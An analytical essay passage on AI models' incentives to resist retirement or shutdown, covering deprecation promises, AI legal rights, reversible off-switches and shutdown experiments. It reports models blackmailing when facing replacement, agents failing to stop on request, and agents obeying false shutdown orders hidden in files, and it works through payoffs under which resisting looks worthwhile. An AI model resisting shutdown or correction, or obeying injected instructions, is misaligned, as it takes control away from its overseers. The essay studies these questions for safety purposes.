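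Anthropic's first reason is safety. In tests, some Claude models had taken harmful actions when they faced replacement and had "not [been] given any other means of recourse". Anthropic says training should address part of this, but that the company can also make retirement less likely to provoke such behaviour. Its other reasons are the loss to users and researchers and, most speculatively, the possibility that models have interests of their own.

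In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement and asked for a standard interview process, which Anthropic then created. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company made an exception and kept it available to paying subscribers. It also gave the model a newsletter, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*.

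For most retired models, the promise covers much less. A stored model cannot finish a project, answer a user or affect what its successor does, so a model with goals in the world would lose nearly as much as if Anthropic had deleted it. It might still be restarted, but Anthropic says only that it hopes to make past models public again. A reader commenting on *Anthropic Commits to Model Weight Preservation* suggested running old models occasionally, on the theory that this would do more than storage to satisfy a drive for self-preservation.

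Retraining raises a different problem, because keeping the old weights preserves the old goals only on a disk, while the version that people use pursues new ones. Perimeter could reassure Soviet leaders because it guaranteed the outcome they cared about. The equivalent for a model would be a guarantee that its successor would pursue the same goals, which Anthropic does not promise.

A promise works only if the model thinks the developer is likely enough to keep it. In the earlier example, accepting replacement left a 30 percent chance of achieving the goal. If the model sees only a one in ten chance that the developer will keep its word, that falls to 3 percent, and resisting with a 5 percent chance of success looks worthwhile again. A president can check fallback arrangements by watching a drill or telephoning a deputy, but a model usually knows only what its training data and current instructions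 contain. Researchers also routinely test models by giving them false accounts of their own replacement, so a model that learned about those experiments would have good reason to doubt both threats and reassurances.

The behaviour of newer models does not show whether the promise has helped. Fiora Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an essay on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, reports that newer Claude models express much less aversion to retirement than older ones. Starlight suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic's safety training changed over the same period. If that change made the models' answers calmer, calm answers are poor evidence that a model has accepted the promise.

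### Legal rights as a reason to cooperate

A legal right is harder to take away than a company's promise, which the company can break or revise. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue for such rights without relying on whether AI systems are conscious. They expect human-level AI systems to have goals that people do not share, which would put the two sides in strategic competition. They argue that existing law would make violence more likely because it lets humans switch off or retrain an AI system at will. The system therefore has reason to strike first, and humans who foresee this have reason to act before it does.

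*Beyond Control* presents this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. This is a bleaker starting point than Schelling's example, in which each side preferred restraint as long as it could trust the other. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage. The two sides could then trade, and each would have something to lose from a fight.

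As an invented example, suppose peace is worth 3 to each side in each period, attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 4, being attacked while peaceful is worth 0, and mutual conflict is worth 1. If the two sides meet only once, both attack. If they may meet again, and any attack would end the peace for good, peace is the better choice as long as the chance of another meeting is at least one in three. If trade raises the value of peace to 3.5, a chance of one in six is enough.

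But a model that its developer will delete tonight has no chance of another meeting, so attacking still has a higher payoff (4) than not attacking (3.5). Rights to trade therefore help least with the model in the blackmail experiments, unless trade is worth more than a successful attack or the model can expect to continue. A contract might help by directing money to the model's goal after its retirement, but humans would then be funding a goal that they may have retired the model to stop.

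The argument also depends on AI systems being strong enough to threaten people but too weak to take what they want without trading. And it takes the conflict of goals as given. Anthropic's results on blackmail give some reason to hope that developers can train models whose goals do not conflict with human control. If they can, people and AI systems will have much less to bargain over.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in an interview quoted in *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose*, objects that rights for AI systems would mean "we're not allowed to shut them down". Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that this confuses a switch that destroys a system with one that suspends it and stores its weights and current state so that someone can restart it. They argue that American law could require a switch that suspends the system even if the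 system had a right to exist, just as it allows quarantine and pre-trial detention for humans, but that permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. They do not propose rights for present systems, which they think do not qualify.

### When continuity conflicts with human control

A reversible off-switch serves both sides in most situations. It leaves the model a chance of running again, and it makes a mistaken shutdown cheaper for humans, who can therefore act on weaker evidence. Other guarantees take more from human control:

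| Guarantee | What it preserves for the model | What humans give up |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | The possibility of a restart | The option of destroying a dangerous model |
| Continued operation | Its influence | The option of switching it off |
| A successor with the same goals | The pursuit of those goals | The option of correcting them |
| A reliable replacement for its work | The completion of its task | Very little, apart from the cost |

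The incentive argument implies that the third guarantee should do the most to reduce a goal-driven model's incentive to resist. It is also the riskiest for a developer to give, because it would benefit a model with harmful goals as much as any other, and those goals may be the reason the developer is replacing the model. The fourth is the easiest to give. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, it had a measurable effect only on resistance that the model justified by citing its task.

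Even stored weights are a risk if the model is dangerous enough. A thief could copy them, or a later manager could restart the model without knowing why it had been switched off. A legal right to continued existence would matter most when the developer wanted to destroy the weights, because it would have to justify doing so in court. The resulting delay would be tolerable only if the developer could suspend the model before the case was heard.

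Human control does not have to depend on the model's consent. When Zhang and colleagues made the necessary step happen by default, agents objected more often but prevented it less often. A shutdown that runs on separate machines the agent has no permission to change would depend even less on its cooperation. The developer could then promise continuity out of caution, without relying on the promise for safety.

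When shutdown depends on the model's cooperation, the model must be able to tell who is entitled to stop it. Biyani and colleagues gave their agents a way to check a digital signature on each shutdown request. Claude Fable 5 failed to stop in 23 percent of one set of programming tasks in earlier runs without the check, and in none with it. The researchers also hid false shutdown orders in files the agents read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one. An agent that stops for anybody is not under legitimate human control either, because an intruder could switch off a hospital's or a network's defences by putting a sentence in a spreadsheet.
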